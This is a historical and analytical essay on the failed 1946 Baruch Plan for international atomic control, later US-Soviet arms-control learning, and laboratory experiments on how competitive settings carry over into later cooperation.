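The Soviet bomb project was still small when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give Washington an advantage in the peace settlement. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme under Lavrenty Beria. His government took a hard line at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September because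 he feared that compromise would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

American policy then softened for a time. Secretary of State James Byrnes, previously a hawk, found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. In November Bush gave him a plan that began with an exchange of basic science, moved on to UN inspection and the gradual sharing of industrial know-how, and ended with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes took a version of it to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

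To prepare for the commission, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its technical advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Their report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mining and refining and carry out every activity with a military use, because they thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would hold a decisive share if the system collapsed. Governments could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, to which the authority would add another isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised this idea as impractical, and later experience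 has not supported it.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946, after making the report tougher on the Soviet Union and better for private mining companies. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan for disarmament. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

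### Who would have had to go first

| Proposal | First step | American bombs | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | States set up the authority | The US begins handing over bombs and plants once the authority exists | None specified |
| Baruch | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | The US gives them up at a late stage | Swift penalties that no government can veto |
| Gromyko | The US destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect | None remain | Each state's own law, with the veto in force |

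Each side wanted the other to begin by giving up something it could not easily recover. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch's plan required it to give up both at once. If the talks then broke down, the United States would still have its bombs and would also know what the Soviet Union had. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before it had any reliable way to check for Soviet ones, at a time when its shrunken post-war forces could not have held Europe against a Soviet invasion.

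Negotiators often deal with such a problem by splitting a bargain into small steps, so that a side loses little if it is cheated. In 1946 the early steps could not be small. Inspectors would have needed very wide access to assure the United States that the Soviet Union had no hidden plants, and the same access would have shown American bomber crews where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. A signed treaty would also have had to survive every stage. By Lieberson's arithmetic, if each of four stages had an 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

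In public the delegates argued mostly about the veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch insisted on including penalties and on denying any government the right to veto them in the Security Council. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto made no practical difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever the council did. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to give up the demand.

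### Lost chance or no chance

Some explanations hold that the decisive damage was done during the war. The historian Martin Sherwin stressed how far Roosevelt had committed himself to an Anglo-American monopoly before the bomb existed. On this reading, by the time Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had seen his allies hide the weapon from him and then use it, and American officials had discovered Soviet spies inside the project. Holloway supports a moderate version of this view. He concludes that the bomb made postwar relations more tense than they would otherwise have been, which implies that they would have been tense without it.

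Secrecy also made the Americans themselves less able to cooperate, and the evidence for this is more direct than the evidence about trust. Because so few people knew of the bomb before Hiroshima, serious work on international control began late. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven. Officials believed that a Soviet bomb was many years away, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, so they saw little urgency in preventing a race. Much of the public believed there was a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep, although scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was already public.

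Other historians hold that better preparation would have made no difference. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Vladislav Zubok and Holloway, describe Stalin as fully committed to his own bomb after August 1945, opposed to foreign inspectors and not much afraid of an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building the bomb. American terms were hardly more flexible. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army, and by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope in the talks and continued them for propaganda. Soviet papers also support these historians' view. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov closely managing their position at the UN, without necessarily believing that an agreement was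 possible or desirable.

Those papers are weaker evidence about 1944. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that most of them concern the last three months of 1946. Both governments had hardened their positions by then, so the papers cannot show how Stalin would have answered an approach before Hiroshima. His aims were also not fully separate from the competition, since he ordered the crash programme two weeks after the Americans used the bomb. Still, he already had a project and a spy network at that point, and it is hard to see why a friendly briefing from Roosevelt would have persuaded him to do without a weapon that his strongest rival possessed.

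Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have rescued the plan. Agreement would have needed very different circumstances, and they list five:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945
- much less conflict between the two powers in Europe and Asia
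- equality in both nuclear and conventional forces
- leaders who worried far more about a distant arms race
- an American attack or other coercion that stopped the Soviet programme

None of these passes the minimal-rewrite rule, and none consists only of more openness during the war. By that standard the second half of 1946 was not a critical juncture for international control. The strongest candidate is the winter of 1945-46, when Byrnes was willing to talk and the United States was drafting a plan to give up its monopoly, but Stalin's programme was already under way. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that their sources cover the American side much better than the Soviet side. Their verdict also allows that wartime competition did real harm. It may have been one of several causes that were each enough to prevent an agreement, in which case removing it alone would not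 have produced one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares artificial intelligence with nuclear technology, finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure.

### What lasted, and the law that cut off Britain

National control of nuclear weapons lasted, but the failure of the 1946 plan may not be the reason. Each government that had the bomb wanted to keep it, and would have had the same reason to refuse international ownership in 1956 or 1966. The idea of an authority that owned the world's uranium had no similar support from governments, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers.

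The American law on atomic energy, which Congress debated in the same months, is a stronger candidate for a critical juncture. The army backed one bill, introduced in October 1945, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival in December that favoured civilian control. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the army's bill, while most of the younger scientists opposed it. The quarrel pushed opponents of civilian control into alliance with opponents of international control, and it took up time that scientists might have spent on the UN talks. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It gave the programme to a civilian commission but kept strict secrecy, and it barred exchanges with other countries, even on industrial uses, until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed.

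The Act made no exception for Britain, which had put its own bomb work aside to join the American project. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments agreed to end it. But the two leaders had kept their agreement from most policymakers, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out. It is easy to imagine a small change to this history. If the relevant committees had known of the promise, they might have added an exception for Britain. Secrecy adopted during the race for the bomb thus helped to produce a law that shut Britain out.

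Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in stages. They agreed on a limited exchange of information in January 1948, but talks on a fuller one collapsed in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime British team who had spied for the Soviet Union. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. In 1954 Congress allowed allies to receive some information for military planning, but not weapon designs. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and later that month Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to seek closer cooperation. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. By July 1958 Congress had amended the Act, and the two governments had signed an agreement to share information on weapon design.

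The reversal took twelve years, and it shows that governments can undo a rule made for competition once their interests align. By 1958 the United States had little left to hide from Britain, which could already make both kinds of bomb, and it had more to gain from sharing work because the Soviet Union seemed to be catching up. The restriction lasted almost nine years after Washington had enough reason to share if that reason was the Soviet test of August 1949, but only about nine months if it was Sputnik. Fuchs's arrest in 1950 also gave American officials a new reason for caution, so inertia cannot explain all of the longer delay.

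This was also an easy case for cooperation. Britain was a competitor for control of the technology but never an enemy, and some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so the two countries had trusted experts and established contacts when the law changed. Even then Congress kept the secrecy rule and allowed design information to go only to allies that had already made substantial progress on weapons of their own, a condition only Britain met at the time.

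## Institutional learning, tested on Soviet-American arms control

Britain and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958 as allies. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they signed a treaty with Britain restricting nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two rivals close to war. Over the next three decades, they limited their arsenals, let each other's inspectors into missile sites and worked together to secure Soviet weapons. If rivalry taught them how to do this, early competition helped later cooperation. But both governments also changed leaders, built larger arsenals and developed new concerns in those years, and any of these changes could have altered their policies even if they had learned nothing from the rivalry.

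### What counts as learning

Institutional learning is a change in an organisation's beliefs or procedures that results from experience. Suppose a government with 10 missiles refuses to discuss limits with a rival that has 100, then agrees once it has 100 of its own. The balance of power explains that change. If the government agrees just after a new leader is elected, the change of leader may explain it. Learning is the better explanation when the same leader changes policy after a relevant experience while the balance of power stays much the same, or when a new leader continues to act on what the previous one learned.

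*Learning and foreign policy* (Levy 1994) distinguishes learning from "structural adjustment", in which policy follows changed conditions and leaders' beliefs have no separate effect. In Levy's view, even a leader who revises probabilities exactly as statisticians recommend may only be adjusting, because the revision follows directly from the evidence.

In his 1987 article, Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government changes its means, from complex learning, in which it also changes its goals. A government that seeks superiority and replaces vulnerable bombers with missiles is engaged in simple learning. If it stops seeking superiority because experience has convinced it that its rival will match every increase, that is complex learning. Learning and interests are therefore not always competing explanations. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye 2011) describes international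 learning as a process in which new knowledge gradually changes how governments understand their interests. It is more useful to distinguish interests that change because the world has changed from those that change because people have come to see the same world differently.

Levy counted wrong lessons as learning, because they change policy too. In 1807 the British seized neutral Denmark's fleet at Copenhagen, and memories of the raid influenced German decisions for a century. Rivals may likewise learn that the other side always cheats, whether or not it does, which would hinder cooperation. Levy also warned that beliefs are hard to measure and that people tend to interpret events through theories they already hold. The psychologist Tetlock identified five uses of the word "learning" in studies of foreign policy, some incompatible, so two scholars can agree on the facts but disagree about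 whether a government learned.

A leader's insight may also be lost when the leader goes, unless an organisation builds it into its routines. According to Levy, this can fail when officials put themselves at risk by telling their superiors the truth, as they did after the Bay of Pigs, the botched American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

### Getting better at the wrong thing

Organisations can also become good at a poor routine and keep it for that reason, which organisation theorists call a competency trap. It is Brian Arthur's example of the two techniques applied inside a single organisation. The old routine works better today, so the organisation never gets the practice that would make a new one better. Early competition could hinder cooperation in this way even if everyone is trying to improve.

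The American bomber force may be an example. Nye recounts that in 1957 its commander, Curtis LeMay, told a civilian investigator that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack. When the investigator objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy. In 1960, when President Eisenhower ordered a single war plan, the force produced one that called for a massive strike that included China, on the grounds that China and the Soviet Union formed one bloc, although the two were already falling out.

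Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so neither LeMay's planners nor civilian strategists could learn from experience that they were wrong. Nye cites the writer Fred Kaplan, who described how the civilians' calculations began as an attempt to gain some control over the weapons and became dogma.

### How experts filled the gap

The same lack of evidence gave some experts unusual influence. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on theories and models supplied by an "epistemic community". He uses the term for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim.

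The arms race had trained many of these people. Adler notes that work in the wartime radar and bomb laboratories, or on later military studies, helped qualify scientists as government advisers. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, had been staff director of a 1957 study of how to defend the country. He wrote that the study convinced him the government could not really protect the population in a global nuclear war.

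In 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought such people together. The Academy's *New Nuclear Age* describes the resulting volume, together with a book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, as the intellectual foundation for managing nuclear danger. The central idea of the 1960 essays, as Carter summarises it in *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control*, is that two rivals can often agree to limit a weapon when each no longer hopes to gain an advantage from it but fears that the other might gain one.

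Missile defence was the most important application. In a hypothetical example, country A has 1,000 warheads and country B has interceptors that can stop 80. If A attacks first, 920 warheads get through, so the defence is almost useless. But if B attacks first and destroys 900 of A's warheads, A can reply with only 100, and B's interceptors stop all but 20. A modest defence therefore protects B mainly when B strikes first. A knows this, so it has a reason to build more warheads or to fire early in a crisis. If neither country has missile defences, neither gains much by striking first.

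According to Adler, the American government chose this theory as the basis for negotiation, the idea spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It spread partly through official talks and partly through the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 onwards. An observer whom Adler quotes said that Western participants in the official technical talks often expected to convince the other side by logic.

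Adler explains convincingly where the idea came from, but less convincingly why political leaders adopted it. The arms controllers were several factions united against common opponents, including a second school of experts with plans for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Most senior American officers found the arms controllers' theories odd. Political leaders had to choose between the schools, and they may have chosen the one that suited their budgets or their diplomacy. Even if they did, the experts made a difference, because a president who wants an agreement needs someone who can say what it should limit.

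### Five areas, unevenly learned

In 2011 Nye wrote that the beliefs of the Soviet and American governments converged in four of the five areas from his 1987 article. He did not list the fifth, the structure of deterrent forces.

| Area | What both sides came to believe | Where learning fell short | Early joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both | Some officers on each side still thought victory possible | Joint statement, 1985 |
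| Control problems | False alarms and accidents could lead to war | Rules for accidents and naval incidents came only in the early 1970s | Hotline, 1963 |
| Proliferation | Exported nuclear technology might not stay peaceful | American industry and its allies in Congress fought limits on plutonium in 1977 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Arms race stability | The race was volatile, costly and risky | More than two decades passed before formal cooperation | Treaties of 1972 |
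| Force structure | Little in common | Each side kept improving its weapons | Limits on launchers, 1972 |

American and Soviet leaders learned separately, from weapons tests and briefings, how destructive nuclear weapons were. Adler quotes Eisenhower as saying of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Nikita Khrushchev recalled that after learning the facts he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that neither side could ever use the weapons. Neither man needed the other's agreement to reach this belief. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made their governments' first joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won.

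Not everyone came to share these beliefs. In 1965 a Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, while a lieutenant colonel warned that giving up the possibility of victory would disarm the troops morally. Nye cites both, along with Westerners who doubted that Soviet leaders had learned much. He also quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suggested that early American restraint may have owed more to moral and public-relations concerns than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis is right, some of the restraint that seems to have been learned from the rivalry was there from the beginning.

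Proliferation looks at first like a case of complex learning, because both governments had used nuclear assistance to win friends and later worked together to restrict it. The United States was slow to change, which Nye blames on the lobby that grew up around Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. That programme helped provide India with material for its 1974 nuclear explosion. The two American bodies set up to keep nuclear technology under civilian control had come to give more priority to promoting it.

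Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers cooperated to preserve their dominance, because both feared that new nuclear states would be harder to control. On this less flattering account, their goal stayed the same and only their means changed.

The best example of learning in force structure shows that better knowledge of a rival can help a government build weapons as well as limit them. After watching the Soviet Union keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons, the US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to do the same.

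### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

Khrushchev is an unusually good test case because he led the Soviet Union both before and after the missile crisis of October 1962. *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis (Weil 2011), compared his policies year by year from 1955 to 1963 and weighed learning against other explanations, namely the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and domestic politics. Weil concluded that learning is most likely after a dramatic "formative event", in this case the crisis. The thesis mainly measured whether Khrushchev coerced the United States or accommodated it. Weil acknowledges that a shift between the two might show only a change of tactics, so he also used memoirs and official records to trace beliefs. Soviet negotiators had already been accommodating about nuclear tests during the earlier crisis over Berlin, which complicates the conclusion.

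Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, also thinks that failure in Cuba convinced Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing. This was simple learning, because Khrushchev's underlying aim was still to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. It was also an extremely dangerous way to learn. Had the crisis ended in war, there would have been no later treaties to credit to it, so this success is little evidence of how often leaders learn restraint from such crises.

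The hotline is the clearest addition to the two governments' capacity to cooperate. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and in June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct link. They could have built one years earlier but did so only after experiencing the delay, even though any two nuclear powers might want a link that is cheap and gives neither an advantage.

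The negotiators of the test ban had a longer record of failure to learn from. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes the moratorium on nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted nearly three years. Talks on a permanent ban stalled, partly because neither side could be sure of detecting violations, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The 1963 treaty avoided the detection problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Atmospheric tests are easy to detect from a distance. The negotiators had learned from years of rivalry and failed talks which tests they could agree to ban.

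Fear of a West German bomb may explain the timing better. Cameron describes an implicit bargain around the treaty in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. Between 1964 and 1966, the Johnson administration reached a similar understanding with Moscow, which McDonnell calls critical but often overlooked. The two superpowers agreed on how far NATO allies could share in nuclear arrangements, which cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's first test, in October 1964, had made both superpowers more anxious about which country would be next. Even so, American officials learned only gradually, through repeated contacts, that Moscow shared their worry.

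### Satellites and delegations in 1972

The satellite verification that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1972 came out of their competition in intelligence. In July 1955 Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air, but the Soviet government rejected the plan two weeks later. Both sides then built reconnaissance satellites, which each could use to count the other's missile silos without its permission.

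The negotiations also created experts on the Soviet side. Nye reports that Soviet officers complained early in the talks because the Americans discussed secret military information in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation. These discussions informed those civilians and widened debate within the Soviet government. The talks also helped produce a more sophisticated generation of younger officers who took part. Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, thought that more contact with Americans would turn Soviet soldiers into "something more than just martinets".

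This does not explain why the governments wanted an agreement in 1972. The Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Cameron adds that by the late 1960s people in both blocs were tired of the costs of the Cold War, which gave both leaderships a reason to show progress. Parity and weariness can explain the decision to sign, but a separate treaty restricting defences, which most people would regard as harmless, is hard to explain without Adler's experts. It is less clear whether Soviet leaders accepted the American theory or simply wanted to stop an American defence system, since either motive would have led them to sign.

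### Inspectors, and weapons without a state

Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors since the talks of 1946, but Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, reversed this policy. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* notes that he halted underground tests from 1985 to 1987 and accepted American scientists and their seismic equipment near Soviet nuclear sites. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. The treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, some at short notice, and to station inspectors permanently outside a missile plant.

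The rivalry had already produced much of what the inspectors needed. American intelligence had estimated the number and location of Soviet missiles, so officials could check the declarations against those estimates. Seismologists had spent decades learning to tell explosions from earthquakes in order to monitor tests. But the decision to let the inspectors in came under a new leader, Gorbachev. The same entry says he believed that security between the superpowers could only be mutual, whereas Khrushchev had often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism. This is the best evidence of complex learning in this history, and the hardest to separate from a change of leader. Gorbachev may have learned from his predecessors' failures, or he may have held different beliefs from the start and gained the power to act on them.

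The contacts outlasted the Soviet state. In 1988 weapons scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to compare methods of checking a limit on the size of tests. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The US Congress had just voted money to help secure and dismantle them, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By the end of 1996 the last warheads in the other three countries had been moved to Russia. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together on the security of nuclear material, and some of the scientists already knew each other from 1988.

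The programme existed mainly because Russia needed money and the United States feared that weapons or material would be stolen. Earlier experience better explains how quickly the work began, because each side had specialists who understood the other's weapons and knew whom to call. They could not preserve the programme once the Russian government no longer wanted it. Russia declined to renew the main agreement on its old terms when it expired in 2013.

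### Arms control as competition

The treaties may not have been cooperation in the ordinary sense. Cameron quotes the historian John Maurer's observation that arms control "is not always a cooperative enterprise". Maurer argues from the Nixon administration's records that American officials also used negotiations to gain an advantage. They hoped to slow the growth in Soviet missile numbers and shift the competition to technology, where the United States was ahead.

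A good deal of evidence supports this argument. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the test ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground testing it still permitted. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. By 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers while accuracy and speed of delivery kept improving. Schelling assumed that the purpose of arms control was stability, but these omissions are unsurprising if the purpose was to compete on better terms.

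Cameron argues that the United States also built new weapons because it had to convince its allies that it would still defend them. Reassured allies had less reason to build their own nuclear weapons, and both superpowers wanted to prevent proliferation. On this account, the United States could sincerely seek arms limits while it kept modernising its forces.

Governments can build a shared capacity to cooperate even when their motives are competitive. A government that wants an arms treaty only for its own gain still has to define a launcher, agree on how to count one and set up a place to bring complaints. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission for such complaints. Officials gain the same practice in using these procedures whatever their motives, and their successors can apply it to other purposes.

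Maurer's point does mean, however, that a signed treaty doesn't show that two governments have learned to trust each other, because both may have signed expecting to win from it. The point also fits McDonnell's finding that agreements between nuclear rivals are more likely to last when neither side sees relative gains as relevant, since a government that signs to gain an advantage has a reason to leave when the advantage disappears.

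### What survived the treaties

According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, strategic arms control had become deeply embedded in superpower relations by the end of the Cold War. All three of the best-known limits have since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

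The end of the ABM Treaty did little damage to the two countries' ability to cooperate. Three weeks before it lapsed, their presidents signed another treaty on warhead numbers. When an older treaty with detailed inspections expired in December 2009, negotiators needed only about four more months to finish New START, and they adapted many of its procedures from the old treaty. The officials, definitions and inspection methods were still available, so once both governments wanted an agreement, they could produce one within about a year of starting talks.

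The INF Treaty's inspections, by contrast, had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, because both sides had long since destroyed the missiles it banned. When the dispute over the new Russian missile began years later, the two governments could still discuss it in the treaty's commission, but they could no longer send inspectors. More inspections would have made it easier to establish the facts, but they might not have saved the treaty, since both governments also complained that it did not bind China.

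New START's inspections and data exchanges ended before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and both sides stopped exchanging regular data on their forces. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after expiry if the United States did the same. Such a promise can restrain both sides, but it doesn't provide for inspections or data exchanges.

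Some of the capacity built up since 1963 is therefore unused rather than lost. Both countries still have satellites that can count silos and submarines, and earlier treaties contain workable definitions and inspection rules. Other capacity is eroding, as inspectors retire and their replacements have never visited the other side's bases. Without data exchanges, each government has to estimate changes that the other once reported in writing, and the errors may build up. Each side's expectation that the other will comply has probably suffered most, since each now accuses the other of breaking or abandoning past agreements.

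The renewal of 2009-10 shows that capacity can survive a gap of a few months between treaties. The gap that began in 2020 is a much harder test because it has no clear end. While neither government is seriously trying to negotiate a treaty, outside observers cannot tell whether they are unable to or only unwilling. That will become clear only if both want a treaty again. If they then need several years to rebuild what their predecessors had in 2010, the capacity was lost.

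## Habits carried from one setting to another: the experimental evidence

The United States and the Soviet Union raced for nuclear weapons only once, so nobody can observe how their officials would have negotiated after a milder race. Experimenters can study a much smaller version of the question by randomly assigning people to a setting that rewards either cooperation or self-interest, then giving everyone the same new task. Random assignment rules out a lasting conflict of interest as the explanation for a difference between the groups, whereas with governments that explanation is nearly always possible.

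### Carry-over, imprinting and path dependence

Carry-over, which experimenters call behavioural spillover, is the effect of behaviour learned in one setting on behaviour in another with different incentives. The definition requires different incentives to exclude responses to present conditions, such as an official staying secretive because the other side is still spying. An official who is just as secretive with a partner who has no reason to spy may be carrying over a habit.

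Imprinting is the lasting mark that conditions during a brief formative period leave on an organisation or person. The term comes from studies of young birds, some of which attach themselves to the first moving thing they see. Marquis and Tilcsik (2013), in *Imprinting*, set three conditions. The organisation or person must go through a short sensitive period in which outside influences have an unusually strong effect, come to reflect its surroundings during that period, and keep those features after the surroundings change. Strict secrecy that lasts long into peacetime at an agency founded during a war is not enough to establish imprinting. If a much older agency came out of the same war just as secretive, being new made no difference, so there was no sensitive period.

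Carry-over and imprinting both concern what people or organisations bring with them from the past, whereas path dependence concerns the course of events and can occur without any habits. Railway gauges, for example, persisted because new lines had to connect with old ones, whatever engineers preferred. Carry-over may fade within minutes and change nothing in the long run. It leads to path dependence only if something makes the early effect last, for instance if the first few moves in a new setting determine what everyone does afterwards.

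### When cooperation can last

Much of the experimental work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whether cooperation can last depends on the payoffs *T* (temptation to defect), *R* (reward for mutual cooperation) and *P* (punishment for mutual defection), and on δ, the probability that the same two players will play another round.

Suppose again that both players cooperate until one defects and then defect for good. A pair can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in all, so steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) to each player. A player who defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

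R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator, *T* − *R*, is a player's immediate gain from defecting. The denominator, *T* − *P*, is the difference between the payoff in that round and the payoff in each later round. A larger temptation raises the threshold, so cooperation needs a longer expected future. The payoff *S*, for cooperating while the partner defects, does not appear because the formula compares only two plans, and neither leads to that outcome with this partner. *S* still matters to anyone deciding whether to risk cooperating.

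In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) used this theory to create two laboratory environments. In the cooperative one, the payoffs *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* were 5, 4, 1 and 0, so the threshold was (5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or 0.25. The chance of another round was 7/8, far above that threshold. Against a partner using the strategy described above, steady cooperation was worth 32 units and immediate defection 12. In the uncooperative environment, *T* was 6, which raised the threshold to (6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or 0.4, and the chance of another round was only 1/8. Cooperation was then worth about 4.6 units and defection about 6.1, so no cooperative arrangement could last.

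### Fifty rounds, then a different game

In the first experiment, 96 people played about fifty rounds in either a cooperative or an uncooperative environment. Those in the cooperative environment cooperated about 71% of the time, and those in the uncooperative one about 15%. The uncooperative group started with more money, so the two groups finished this stage with similar earnings.

Everyone then made a series of one-time decisions with anonymous partners, without learning the results as they went. In the dictator game, one person divides 100 units with another who has no say. In the public goods game, four people each decide how much of 100 units to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally among the four. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the giver, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In the trust game, one player can give 50 units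 to another, who receives three times as much and may return some. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

| Decision | After the cooperative environment | After the uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share given in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share put into the common pool | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
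| Players who handed over money in the trust game | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 38.3% | 35.0% |

All the differences except the fourth were statistically significant. The dictator game gives the clearest evidence of carry-over because the recipient can't reward or punish the giver, so the giver's expectations of the recipient should not matter. Givers might still have guessed from their earlier partners how generous people in the room were. To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version in which 237 people divided money with outsiders who had not played the earlier game. Participants gave 27.4% after the cooperative environment and 16.5% after the uncooperative one.

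A second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, tested whether the environments also affected norms. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Those from the cooperative environment spent about a quarter more on punishing the most selfish acts, so they enforced a standard of behaviour on others as well as acting generously themselves. But the two groups punished low contributors to a common pool about equally.

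Carry-over also seemed to depend on how people thought. After the games, participants answered three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, the difference between environments was about 16 percentage points among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, and was not significant among the 31 who got all three right. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a ministry that drafts its positions over months should be less influenced by habit than an official answering on the spot. But 31 people are too few to establish the pattern, and a ministry's drafts may start from the assumptions of earlier ones.

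The experiment had no group with a neutral history, so it can't show which environment caused the difference. The cooperative environment may have made people more generous, the uncooperative one may have made them less so, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans without any prior treatment would resemble the cooperative group, because their daily life already rewards cooperation. If so, the uncooperative environment lowered cooperation, which fits the view that early competition hinders it. Besides having different payoffs and odds of another round, the environments differed in the number of partners. People met 45 successive partners in the uncooperative environment and 10 in the cooperative one, so some of the effect may have come from dealing with so many strangers.

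### Is it the competing that matters?

Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma differs somewhat from trying to beat someone. *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes* (Buser and Dreber, 2016) tested the effect of a contest directly. 1,700 people recruited online spent two minutes setting slider bars to 50 and earned money under one of four payment schemes. Everyone then received 80 cents and chose how much to put into a common pool with three people they had not dealt with before. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the four, so each cent contributed returned half a cent to the giver.

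| Scheme | Pay for each correct slider | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 4 cents for everyone | 52 cents |
| Competition | 16 cents for the best of four, nothing for the rest | 46 cents |
| Lottery | 16 cents for one person in four, chosen at random | 45 cents |
| Competition with feedback | As in competition, but people learned at once whether they had won | 42 cents |

The competition lowered contributions by about an eighth, even though withholding money from the pool could not improve anyone's chance of winning. It also did not make people work harder, since they moved about as many sliders under every scheme.

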